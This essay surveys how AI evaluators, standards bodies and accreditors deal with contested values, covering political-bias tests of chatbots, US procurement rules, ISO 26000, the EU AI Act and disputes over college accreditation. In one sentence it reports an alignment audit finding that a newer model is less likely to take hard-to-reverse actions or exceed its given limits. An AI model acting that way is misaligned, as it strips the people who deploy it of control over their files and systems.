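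Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) mention another definition of fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of every other group's. In the example, the tool leaves about 56% of group A and 82.5% of group B unflagged, and the first figure is 68% of the second. The tool also fails this rule, although it passes on predictive value and on missed reoffenders.

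Even the base rates depend on a choice about how to measure reoffending. Courts mostly know about arrests and convictions, so if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will seem to reoffend more often. An auditor who uses arrests as the measure is judging how far to trust the police records, and that judgment affects *p*.

Raman and colleagues conclude that for general-purpose AI, whose uses nobody can list beforehand, prescribing processes is better than prescribing fair outcomes. They want companies to disclose who uses their models and to evaluate the models at several levels, from raw output to effects on society. This seems sensible for a model that may end up in a hospital or a bank. But this approach postpones the choice between kinds of equality until someone knows the setting, and the people gathering the information still have to decide which groups to count.

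### Asking ordinary people

One response is to let the public make these judgments. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, 2026) studied how 110 people recruited online would audit government AI. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios based on real uses, such as allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. Each participant judged up to three, rating how risky a mistake would be and naming the groups it might hurt.

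The answers weren't arbitrary. On average, participants rated the risk of immigration fraud detection at 4.33 out of 5 and renewable energy planning at 3.20. They tended to give higher ratings to scenarios the researchers considered more severe, but the link was weak, with ratings rising 0.14 points for each step on the researchers' own five-point scale. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one of the groups the researchers expected, but on average they named only about half of them.

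About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between people, with some participants consistently seeing more danger than others. This result matters most for choosing graders, since a small panel could rate a system as riskier than another panel would simply because of who was on it. Balancing the panel by age, income or race might not help much, because none of the demographic measures predicted the ratings, and neither did answers to a standard values questionnaire. However, with 110 participants, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

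Jackson and colleagues conclude that good auditors reason about values as well as find errors, and that ordinary people can do this. The first claim is convincing, but the evidence for the second is weaker because the study scored participants against the researchers' own ratings. When participants named veterans as a group at risk and the researchers hadn't, the analysis counted a false positive, though perhaps the participants had thought of something the researchers missed. Agreement between participants and researchers is useful evidence that they shared a sense of what is serious, but it doesn't show that either was right.

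The participants had also worked through an example featuring Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and jobs. The researchers admit this may have nudged people towards questions of social equity, which may partly explain why 73.6% rejected basing decisions only on objective data. People's stated principles were not entirely consistent. While 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and ignore those needs. A county that wanted the public to choose between equal predictive value and equal false positive rates would have to explain the choice much more concretely than is possible in a survey item.

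### When neutrality is the property under test

Evaluators disagree about what political neutrality consists of, even though it ought to be the easiest property to test without taking sides. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) called a clear and practical definition an urgent need. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledged that there was still no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

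Anthropic's own test uses pairs of requests from opposite sides. One request might be for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other isn't even-handed. The test used 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including arguments, jokes and stories. Anthropic also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views.

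The even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. Test conditions differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation) and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's prompt.

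In this test, values enter at the later steps through the choice and weighting of topics. The topics come from current American politics, and all count equally. A model could be completely one-sided on one of the 150 topics, in all nine kinds of task, and lose less than one percentage point, even if voters cared about that topic most. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion. That would also be a value judgment, since it would give less protection to people whose main concern few others share.

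The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models being compared, so it graded its own responses as well as the others'. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the test, the grader chose between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and a pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave the last option a probability above 50%. A pair at 51% therefore counted the same as one at 99%.

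Anthropic checked the grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Chance could account for much of this, since two graders that each said "even-handed" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, which Anthropic calls moderate. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, and they probably are. But where people disagree about whether two answers are equally good, a consistent grader applies one of the disputed views every time.

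The two AI graders also disagreed about polite non-answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them politely noted that the issue was complex but never did what the user asked. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. Deciding whether a polite non-answer wrongs the user requires a judgment about fair treatment, and the written grading rules evidently allowed either judgment.

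OpenAI had published a different kind of test a month earlier. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five versions running from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
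- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions biased the models' answers more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most questions aren't about politics.

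Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things. Anthropic's main measure is whether a model helps both sides equally, so a model that offers its opinion on gun control can still do well on it, though OpenAI would mark that model down. A model that never gives an opinion but writes better speeches for one party would do badly on Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's might miss the problem because its grader doesn't compare matched requests.

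### The 2026 tests

Later tests gave seemingly contradictory results. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked the models behind popular chatbots more than two dozen questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, with a limit of 30 words per answer. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones just once. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%, according to The Decoder. Even Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones.

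Four months later, Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked Grok and OpenAI's GPT whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. They found that the models favoured no single party and mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics, though Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Danish researchers, who tested a partly different set of models earlier in the year, concluded that chatbots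 are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice.

Grok has therefore appeared even-handed, left-leaning and overwhelmingly Republican within a year. The tests covered different versions, and its developer may have changed it in between, but much of the difference surely comes from the questions. A model can, without contradiction, write equally good essays for both parties, argue for higher taxes when it has only 30 words, and pick the same party whenever it is told not to hedge. Companies and critics argue over which tests are realistic. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the *Post*'s findings and that Convovo's test, which used a developer interface, didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context.

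Realism is partly a factual matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. An evaluator who weights test cases by frequency would almost ignore Convovo's question, but one who weights them by stakes might consider it the most important in the set, because a biased answer could directly change a vote. The usage data can't show which weighting to use.

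People don't always want balance from a model. The *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. That was the neutral answer by the *Post*'s measure, but some readers will think it was also the worst one. Schaul quotes Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor, who says that neutrality is only one of the values people care about and is more concerned about harm to vulnerable groups.

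Other definitions have their own problems. Brookings gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale, which makes the midpoint the natural standard, but the midpoint varies between countries and elections. A study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business relied instead on whether users perceive a slant. This lets the public decide, but if most users believe something false, an accurate answer will look slanted.

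Anthropic has since reported even-handedness scores of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that figure. In its own small test, a grader from outside Anthropic judged two of the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This result is encouraging but can't confirm the 99%, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 92%.

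### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires political neutrality in the language models federal agencies buy. It does not cover models sold to other customers. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

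Parts of the order are easy to apply without taking sides. It cites as a failure an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, and anyone can check a portrait of George Washington for such changes. But the only dogma it gives as an example is DEI, which the administration opposes. Suppose a personnel office asks a model how to write a job advertisement, and it suggests wording that won't put women off. Some people would call that competent advice and others would call it DEI. An evaluator certifying compliance with the order would have to choose between those views. According to Schaul, the order led Democrats to fear that AI would start tilting to the right.

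The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles in December 2025, but its guidance contains no standard test or pass mark. Agencies must obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model cards (summaries of how a model works and how it performed in tests), and users must have a way to report answers that breach the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. This approach has the advantage of avoiding an official list of correct political answers, but it leaves vendors and individual agencies to work out what neutrality means in each contract.

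The order also gives developers a reason to produce their own evidence. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's even-handedness test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show why Anthropic published the test, and the company had been reporting political bias results since February 2025, before the order. But any company that sells to the government now benefits from having a political bias score to show, and it can choose the definition of bias used to calculate that score.

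The government has also run a political test itself. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Most of it concerned performance, cost and security, but CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

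Much of that finding can be factual. Soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and a model that denies it is wrong in any country. But an evaluator who calls a narrative about who ought to govern Taiwan "misleading" relies on a political position as well as historical facts. The larger value judgment was the choice of what to measure. CAISI counted agreement with the Chinese government's narratives and published no matching score for the US government's. An American agency worried about foreign propaganda has good reason to run such a test, but it measures only one slant and can't show which model is more neutral overall. A Chinese institute could test for agreement with the US government's narratives and might well find that the American models did worse.

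### Testing against the developer's own rules

An evaluator can avoid many of these arguments by testing a model against its developer's specification. OpenAI's political test does almost exactly this. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec's standards of objectivity, then used them to develop the grading instructions. A refusal counts as biased only if the model had no valid justification for it under the Model Spec.

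With this kind of evaluation, OpenAI can tell whether a new model follows its rules better than the last one did, and outsiders can hold the company to its public promises. It also separates the complaint that the model broke the rules from the complaint that the rules are bad, which people often confuse. Deciding whether a model broke the rules still takes some judgment, though. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't get perfect scores from its grader.

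A better score on OpenAI's test couldn't answer the second complaint, which is about the standard behind the score. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, had asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for the 2025 government shutdown. The group rejected the idea that bias appears mainly when users ask emotionally charged questions, and argued that OpenAI needed a broader understanding of what bias is.

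How much this matters depends on which rules the evaluator is testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had the best scores yet on the company's automated alignment audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. The company reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Those are Anthropic's values, but nearly everyone who gives an AI access to their files shares them. People agree less about when a model should volunteer a political opinion.

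Specifications can also conflict with themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be factually accurate. A user might ask for help with a letter complaining about record crime when crime has been falling. Correcting the claim would serve accuracy, but some users would hear it as an unsolicited opinion. An evaluator who marks the correction right or wrong is using their own judgment to fill a gap in the specification.

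The developer also decides where its rules apply. Anthropic says in a footnote that its even-handedness standards don't bind customers who build their own products on Claude. These customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. A campaign group could therefore build a chatbot that argues for only one side of the abortion debate, and an evaluator could truthfully report that it conforms to the developer's rules.

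## How have standards bodies dealt with contested values?

If developers shouldn't write the standards for their own products, a standards body is the obvious alternative. Standards bodies are used to getting rivals to agree, and they usually describe their work as technical. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy trace this view in *Engineering Rules* (2019), a history of standard setting since 1880. The engineers who built the system believed that committees of experts, drawn from both makers and users, could find the best solution through patient discussion and keep commercial and national politics out of their decisions.

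That belief works well for screw threads. Two manufacturers may want different threads, but both gain from having a common one, and neither has a moral objection to the other's choice. The belief is harder to apply to discrimination or acceptable risk.

ISO defines consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned (quoted in Ward, 2011, *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility*). It needn't be unanimous. Such consensus is good evidence that the main parties can accept a standard, but not that the standard is right. Somebody also has to decide which parties are important.

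### A battery additive and a dismissed director

The US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to avoid judging products. It tested goods mainly for other government agencies and usually published results for a whole class of material, without brand names. NIST's official history, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, explains why publishing results was still risky. If the bureau named a product that failed, the maker could complain of unfair treatment, and if it praised one, competitors could complain. If it condemned a whole class, any maker could reply that his product was different.

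Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold AD-X2, a powder for reviving dead car batteries. It consisted mainly of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, and the National Bureau of Standards had been condemning battery additives since 1925, according to Martin (2025), a historian of science. But Ritchie had many customer testimonials and the support of a retired Berkeley chemistry professor. Schooley recounts in *Allen V. Astin* that more than 20 senators eventually became involved. The bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found no benefit. Its director, Allen Astin, later admitted that the bureau had departed from its usual practice by letting the National Better Business Bureau name the product when publishing the findings.

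On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Three days later the order was suspended, after Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, helped persuade the postmaster general to do so. Weeks had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. In March he had Astin asked to resign. He told a Senate committee that the bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

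Most newspapers that commented saw this as political interference in science, and they were largely right. But Weeks made a reasonable point about the cost of mistakes. If the bureau's "foot slips", he said, a small business faces the vast power of the government. This is inductive risk from the seller's side. How much evidence the government should need before it stops a seller's mail is a value judgment, and a commerce secretary is entitled to a view on it. But Weeks conflated that judgment with the separate question of whether the powder works.

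The senators who questioned Astin in June kept asking how so many experienced customers could be wrong. He answered that a fleet owner could learn whether the powder worked only by treating half the batteries, using both halves in the same way and checking them every month. Customers also had another reason to see improvement, because Ritchie's instructions told them to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, all of which can help a weak battery without any powder.

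Astin also insisted that the bureau was a "fact finding organization" and that other agencies did the regulating. Senator Homer Ferguson replied that it could "regulate pretty well" through Post Office fraud orders. The bureau couldn't punish anyone, but its finding was the main reason another agency did. An AI evaluator that only publishes measurements is in much the same position if a regulator has promised to act on them.

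### What saved the bureau?

The bureau's official history says that it followed its policy throughout the affair and still suffered far more than it had over an earlier product test in which it broke the policy. So careful neutrality did not prevent the attack. The order of events in 1953 suggests what ended it:

- **April.** As many as 400 staff threatened to leave, including people working on guided missiles. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the AD-X2 tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect.
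- **August.** Weeks announced that Astin would keep his job.
- **October.** The Academy's committee reported that the bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the data supported its view that AD-X2 was without merit.

Astin was therefore safe two months before the outside review vindicated his tests. By then, a separate committee studying the bureau's general functions had been giving Weeks favourable reports, which probably helped. But Martin seems right that this was a political and institutional victory, won because scientists organised and not because their evidence persuaded the government.

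Neutrality did help indirectly. Edward Thye, the Republican who chaired the hearings, never accepted the test results, but he told Astin he would like to have him as a friend. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had left in 1951 under attack from anti-communists in Congress. Martin thinks things might have gone differently with another director. Cautious physicists surely found it easier to defend a man with no visible politics, though we can't tell from a single case how much this mattered.

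The bureau's director fared better than its findings, which did not prevail in either federal case against Ritchie. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, citing conflicting scientific testimony and a lack of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case, but after 103 sessions its hearing examiner decided that the users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. Ritchie then began advertising AD-X2 as government tested and approved, and the commission ordered him to stop in 1960.

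The committee on the bureau's functions also proposed dividing responsibility for product testing. According to *The Kelly Committee*, a summary published in Physics Today that December, the committee wanted the secretary of commerce to be responsible for the nontechnical side, such as dealings with other agencies, and the bureau's director to control the technical content. This is sensible because it gives the value judgments to someone who answers to voters. The bureau eventually gave up commercial product testing, but a body whose main job is testing AI products can't protect itself by giving up testing.

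### A standard that nobody may certify

ISO took on a much more openly moral subject in ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, published in November 2010. The standard covers seven subjects, including human rights, labour practices and the environment. ISO (2013) credits the work to more than 400 experts and 200 observers from 99 countries, and quotes ISO's secretary-general as saying that openness, impartiality and consensus guided the work, as they guide all ISO standards.

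ISO 26000 sets out what responsible organisations should do, but rules out certifying that they do it. The text uses "should" where a certifiable standard would use "shall", so it contains no requirements to audit against. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000* (2010) reproduces the clause that calls any offer of certification a "misrepresentation" and a "misuse" of the standard. The international association of accreditors also resolved that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000.

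Ward, who took part in the negotiations on behalf of an environmental research institute, describes the official reasons. In 2004 an advisory group told ISO that it had no authority to set social obligations that are properly for governments to decide, and that it should avoid issues that "can only be resolved through political processes". The group also thought the subject too complex and fast-moving for everyone to adopt the same commitments.

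Businesses had more practical reasons for opposing certification. Many feared that campaigners would use the standard against them, and they didn't want to pay for audits. A representative of standards users told Responsible Business (2013) that he had fought hard against certification because of the burden on small and medium-sized firms. Greene writes in *USCIB's Adam Greene says that ISO's member organisations are creating further confusion* that the only group in favour of certification represented consultants. Greene co-chaired the industry group, so he wasn't neutral, but the consultants clearly stood to sell the most services if certification went ahead.

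The text was politically contested even though the standard avoided certification. A draft advised organisations not to discriminate on grounds of sexual orientation. Many national delegations objected, in identical words, that this conflicted with religion, national laws and local culture. Eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa were among the 18 that voted against the draft, although not all of them raised this issue. The negotiators replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships", and six of the eight voted for the final version.

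The compromise worked because a Swedish company could read the new phrase, "personal relationships", as covering gay employees and a Saudi company could read it as not covering them. The consensus was therefore partly about wording. If certification had been allowed, an auditor visiting a company that had dismissed a man for living with another man would have had to decide what the phrase meant. By passing or failing the company, the auditor would have taken a side in the disagreement that the drafters had avoided. This is a better argument against certification than the cost of audits.

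The final standard passed with 93% of the votes that counted. Five participating countries voted against it, namely the United States, Cuba, India, Turkey and Luxembourg. 3BL Media's *ISO 26000* attributes much of the critics' concern to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should act to prevent serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. European Union practice accepts this principle, but the United States rejected it. They disagreed about how much evidence to require before acting, which is the same question Rudner raised, and several hundred experts did not settle it in five years.

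### What the certifiers did anyway

Some firms were selling ISO 26000 certificates before the standard was published. Reuters Events' *Rogue certification of the new sustainabilty standards has become a challenge* names a Hong Kong firm that "awarded" certification to Chinese companies and listed them on its website, and a Swiss firm that ISO asked to stop. In Armenia, a company's chief executive posed for the cameras with a document headed "Confirmation" that a consultant from Vienna had given him. He said the company had passed the ISO 26000 test. According to Responsible Business, the consultant added that no other company in the former Soviet Union had such a certificate.

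ISO's own members found a more respectable way around the ban on certification. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies and has no authority over them, so they were free to write national versions that could be certified, such as Denmark's DS 26001. Greene complained that this reversed ISO's purpose, because an international standard was leading to many different national ones.

The damage seems to have been limited, and ISO's standing doesn't appear to have suffered. *Worth reading* (d'Allesandro, 2011) reports a survey of 66 national standards bodies a year after ISO 26000 was published. Eight had their own social responsibility documents that contained requirements, and ISO's follow-up group had received only about a dozen reports of misuse. At least 40 countries had adopted ISO 26000 as a national standard, and it was ISO's third-best-selling standard.

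ISO could decline to certify without losing much credibility, but it couldn't stop others from supplying the certificates some customers wanted. Similarly, if an AI institute publishes guidance but refuses to give pass marks, a developer will probably find a firm willing to confirm that it has followed the guidance, and most readers won't check whether the institute approves.

### NIST leaves the threshold to the user

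NIST faced contested values again when it published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sets out how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, because NIST holds that this depends on the organisation, the law and the use. Two hospitals could both follow the framework even if one accepted a 2% rate of wrong answers about drug doses and the other accepted only 0.1%.

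NIST's framework for managing AI risk keeps it out of arguments about how much risk is acceptable, but the framework still has to give some idea of which risks to look for. In it, NIST asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of their AI and recommends that people from varied backgrounds take part in decisions. A 2024 companion document on generative AI also covers misinformation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also called for tests of Chinese models, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

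There is little public record of what followed. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) examines all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It rates seven as having a completed public output, 54 as partly carried out, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify publicly. The review describes NIST's work on chip research and AI data centre security, and CAISI's model evaluations, but it doesn't mention a revision of the framework.

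The instruction is harder to resist than Astin's dismissal was. In 1953 scientists could say that a politician was interfering with a measurement. Here the government wanted to change which harms a voluntary guide mentions, and no experiment can show that a guide should mention climate change. The 1953 committee's division of labour would arguably give that choice to the secretary of commerce. But deleting the references is no more neutral than including them. Companies use such lists to decide what to check, so some would stop looking for real, measurable problems. Companies may also stop treating the list as expert advice if each new administration edits it.

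### Fundamental rights in a technical committee

The European Union has given its standards bodies a harder job. Ward explains that, for decades, EU legislation has set the essential requirements for a product and left the "less politically contentious" technical details to European standards bodies. The AI Act, passed in 2024, applies this method to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

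But some of the details are contentious. The Act requires that the risk left after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", and that developers look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination. Anyone who turns this into a test for a hiring system has to choose between equal predictive value and equal error rates. If the committee picks one, engineers and company representatives have decided what kind of equality Europeans are owed. It can also tell developers to choose a measure and document their reasons, which leaves the decision to the company under assessment.

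In the best-known criticism, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making. Companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings, while charities and consumer groups mostly can't. They also pointed out that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

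Later work extends the worry to the people who apply the rules. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied European and British laws that require risk assessments and audits of online platforms. Because these laws leave organisations much freedom over method, Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms may introduce standardised routines that crowd out the more ambitious methods researchers have developed. Something similar could happen under the AI Act wherever a standard is vague.

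Defenders reply that elected legislators set the aims and keep control of the result. The Commission writes the request the committee must answer, and it can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short. Member states and the Parliament can lodge formal objections. If a standard doesn't deal adequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can issue its own specifications. Developers may also ignore the standards and show another way that they comply with the law. The EU's highest court has added some protection, ruling in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law and in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several of them.

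This is a good answer to the charge that private bodies have the last word, but it is less convincing about who decides in practice. To intervene, a legislator would have to notice that a choice of error measure, deep in a technical document, settles a question about equality. Rejecting the document would also leave companies with no standard to follow, possibly for years, so the Commission has a strong reason to accept one that is merely adequate.

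Delays have shown how much the law depends on the committee. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The following month, largely because the standards weren't ready, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

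## What happened to accreditors and auditors who took sides, and to those who did not?

Unlike standards bodies, which can leave it to others to apply what they write, accreditors and auditors have to tell a particular college or factory whether it has passed. If the neutrality trap works as described, those who judge by a contested value should lose credibility, and those who keep to a narrow scope should issue certificates that people misread. Money and law explain much of what happened to the three American accreditors considered here, and one of the two factory disasters in South Asia wasn't really about scope, so these cases fit the pattern less well than they seem to.

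### Two colleges and a diversity standard

Private associations accredit American colleges, and the federal government relies on their decisions. Finkin (1995), in *The Unfolding Tendency in the Federal Relationship to Private Accreditation*, traces this reliance to 1952, when Congress worried that veterans' education benefits were going to "fly by night" schools. Congress told the commissioner of education to list accreditors whose judgment of quality was reliable, which spared officials from judging colleges themselves. A federal official had tried to do so in 1911, sorting colleges by how well their graduates coped with postgraduate work, but the plan caused a political furore and President Taft stopped publication.

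By 1990 colleges needed accreditation to take part in federal student aid. The Middle States Association, which accredited about 500 institutions in the mid-Atlantic region, expected them to have diverse students, staff and governing boards. In March 1990 it ordered Westminster Theological Seminary to show why it should keep its accreditation with no women on its board. Westminster replied that only elders of its denomination could serve, and that church doctrine forbade ordaining women. At about the same time, Middle States put off reaccrediting Baruch College, part of the City University of New York, because it had too few minority staff. It did so even though it had called Baruch "an excellent academic institution", according to *'Diversity' Standards Prompt Review of Accrediting Agency* (Pitsch, 1991).

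Education Secretary Lamar Alexander ordered a review and delayed renewing Middle States' federal recognition. He told a House subcommittee to imagine a security guard, hired to keep guns out of the Capitol, who also balanced the spectators by sex, race and religion. These were important matters, he said, "but those are issues for other people to decide". His staff argued that an accreditor should judge a school against the school's own mission. Middle States replied that all 509 of its members had approved the standard and that the standard was meant to give every student a good education, Education Week (1991) reported.

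Alexander's analogy works only if diversity has nothing to do with the quality of an education, which was the point in dispute. The government had also changed its position on what accreditors should do. As Finkin recounts, federal criteria issued in 1974 required accreditors to foster "nondiscriminatory practices in admissions and employment". The department dropped this requirement in 1988, saying civil rights law covered discrimination well enough. Forbidding discrimination is a weaker demand than requiring a diverse board, but for fourteen years the government had wanted accreditors to do more than assess teaching.

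In December 1991 the members of Middle States softened the standard. Each college could now define diversity to fit its own mission and beliefs, and no college would lose accreditation over diversity alone. *E.D. Renews Recognition of Accrediting Association* (Pitsch, 1992) reports that Alexander renewed the association's recognition the following April, for four years instead of the usual five, and required annual reports on how it used the standard. Middle States had kept its recognition throughout. Later that year Congress barred the secretary from adding requirements for accreditors beyond those in the law, but left accreditors free to add standards of their own.

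### Training doctors to perform abortions

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the hospital programmes that train new American doctors in a specialty. In 1995 its 23 members voted unanimously to require abortion training in obstetrics programmes, after reports that hospitals were neglecting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Training for Abortions to Be Required* reported that programmes that refused risked losing accreditation, which hospitals needed for federal reimbursement. The final wording, reproduced in *Affirmative Provisions in Support of Abortion Training*, exempted programmes and residents with religious or moral objections. All other programmes had to give residents access to the training, if necessary at another institution.

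Supporters saw this as a matter of competence. *Training by Travel* (Rebouché, 2025) quotes a warning that doctors who have never done the procedure in planned settings won't be comfortable with a woman haemorrhaging at 18 weeks in the middle of the night. Opponents, including Cardinal Roger Mahony of Los Angeles, denounced the decision. The council apparently didn't think it had taken a side in the wider dispute. ACGME's *Clarification on Requirements Regarding Family Planning and Contraception* (2017) says that, as an educational accreditor, it had taken no "pro" or "con" position on bills about state funding of abortion. An accreditor can sincerely see a requirement as professional even when many other people see it as a moral stand.

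Congress responded in 1996 with the Coats Amendment. Under the law, governments "shall deem accredited" any programme that would have been accredited but for a standard on abortion training (GovInfo). *Funding for Abortion Training in Ob/Gyn Residency* (Tocce and Severson, 2012) points out that programmes no longer had to claim a moral objection. The council could keep its standard, but a hospital would not lose federal money for ignoring it.

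Even so, the standard seems to have had a large effect. The share of obstetrics programmes with abortion training as a required experience rose from 12% in 1992 to 72% in 2020, according to *Navigating the complexities of out-of-state abortion training in the United States Post-Dobbs*. Rebouché cites lower estimates, of 60% to 64%, for the share that offered routine clinical training in-house before 2022. The standard doesn't explain the whole rise, since a private programme began paying for such training in 1999. But professional expectations evidently had some effect even without the threat of lost funding.

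After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the ACGME told programmes in states with bans to arrange training elsewhere. By an early projection, 2,638 of 6,007 residents were likely or certain to lose access to training in their own state. House Republicans have proposed cutting off federal funds to hospitals that follow the requirement, according to NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Force an Overhaul of Doctors’ Abortion Training*. The dispute continues three decades after the vote, but the requirement remains and the council is still the accreditor.

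### The law school standard

A semi-independent council of the American Bar Association (ABA) accredits law schools. The council's Standard 206 required schools to "demonstrate by concrete action a commitment to diversity and inclusion", including a diverse faculty. The council suspended the standard in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. In April Trump ordered the education secretary to act against accreditors that take a school's diversity into account, the ABA Journal reported, and the council extended the suspension.

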